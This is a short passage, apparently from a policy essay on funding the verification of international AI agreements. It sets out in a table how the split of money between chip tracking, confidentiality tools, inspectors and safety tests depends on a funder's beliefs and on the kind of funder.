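No single percentage fits all of these considerations. The table shows where most new money should go on different assumptions.

| If a funder believes that | Most new money should go to |
|---|---|
| Governments want a deal and mainly fear exposing secrets | Trusted clusters, secure hardware and joint attack tests |
| Cheats would choose hidden sites over declared ones | Tracking chips and finding data centres, until hiding is as risky as cheating at a declared site |
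| Interest is low but could rise suddenly in five or ten years | Confidentiality tools with long lead times, starting now |
| Interest could rise within a year | Inspectors, whistleblower schemes, intelligence and mock inspections |
| Interest will stay low whatever engineers do | Tools with uses outside treaties, and diplomacy |
| Current rules would miss the dangerous systems | Safety tests and better thresholds |

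A funder who holds several of these beliefs with different degrees of confidence has a reason to spread the money. The right share also depends on the funder. An intelligence agency that put half its verification budget into cryptography would be neglecting work that hardly anyone else can do. For a foundation with $10 million, half might be too little, because hiring a few engineers and buying them a server rack to try to break into would noticeably enlarge the field, while the same money would add little to an intelligence agency's search for hidden chips.
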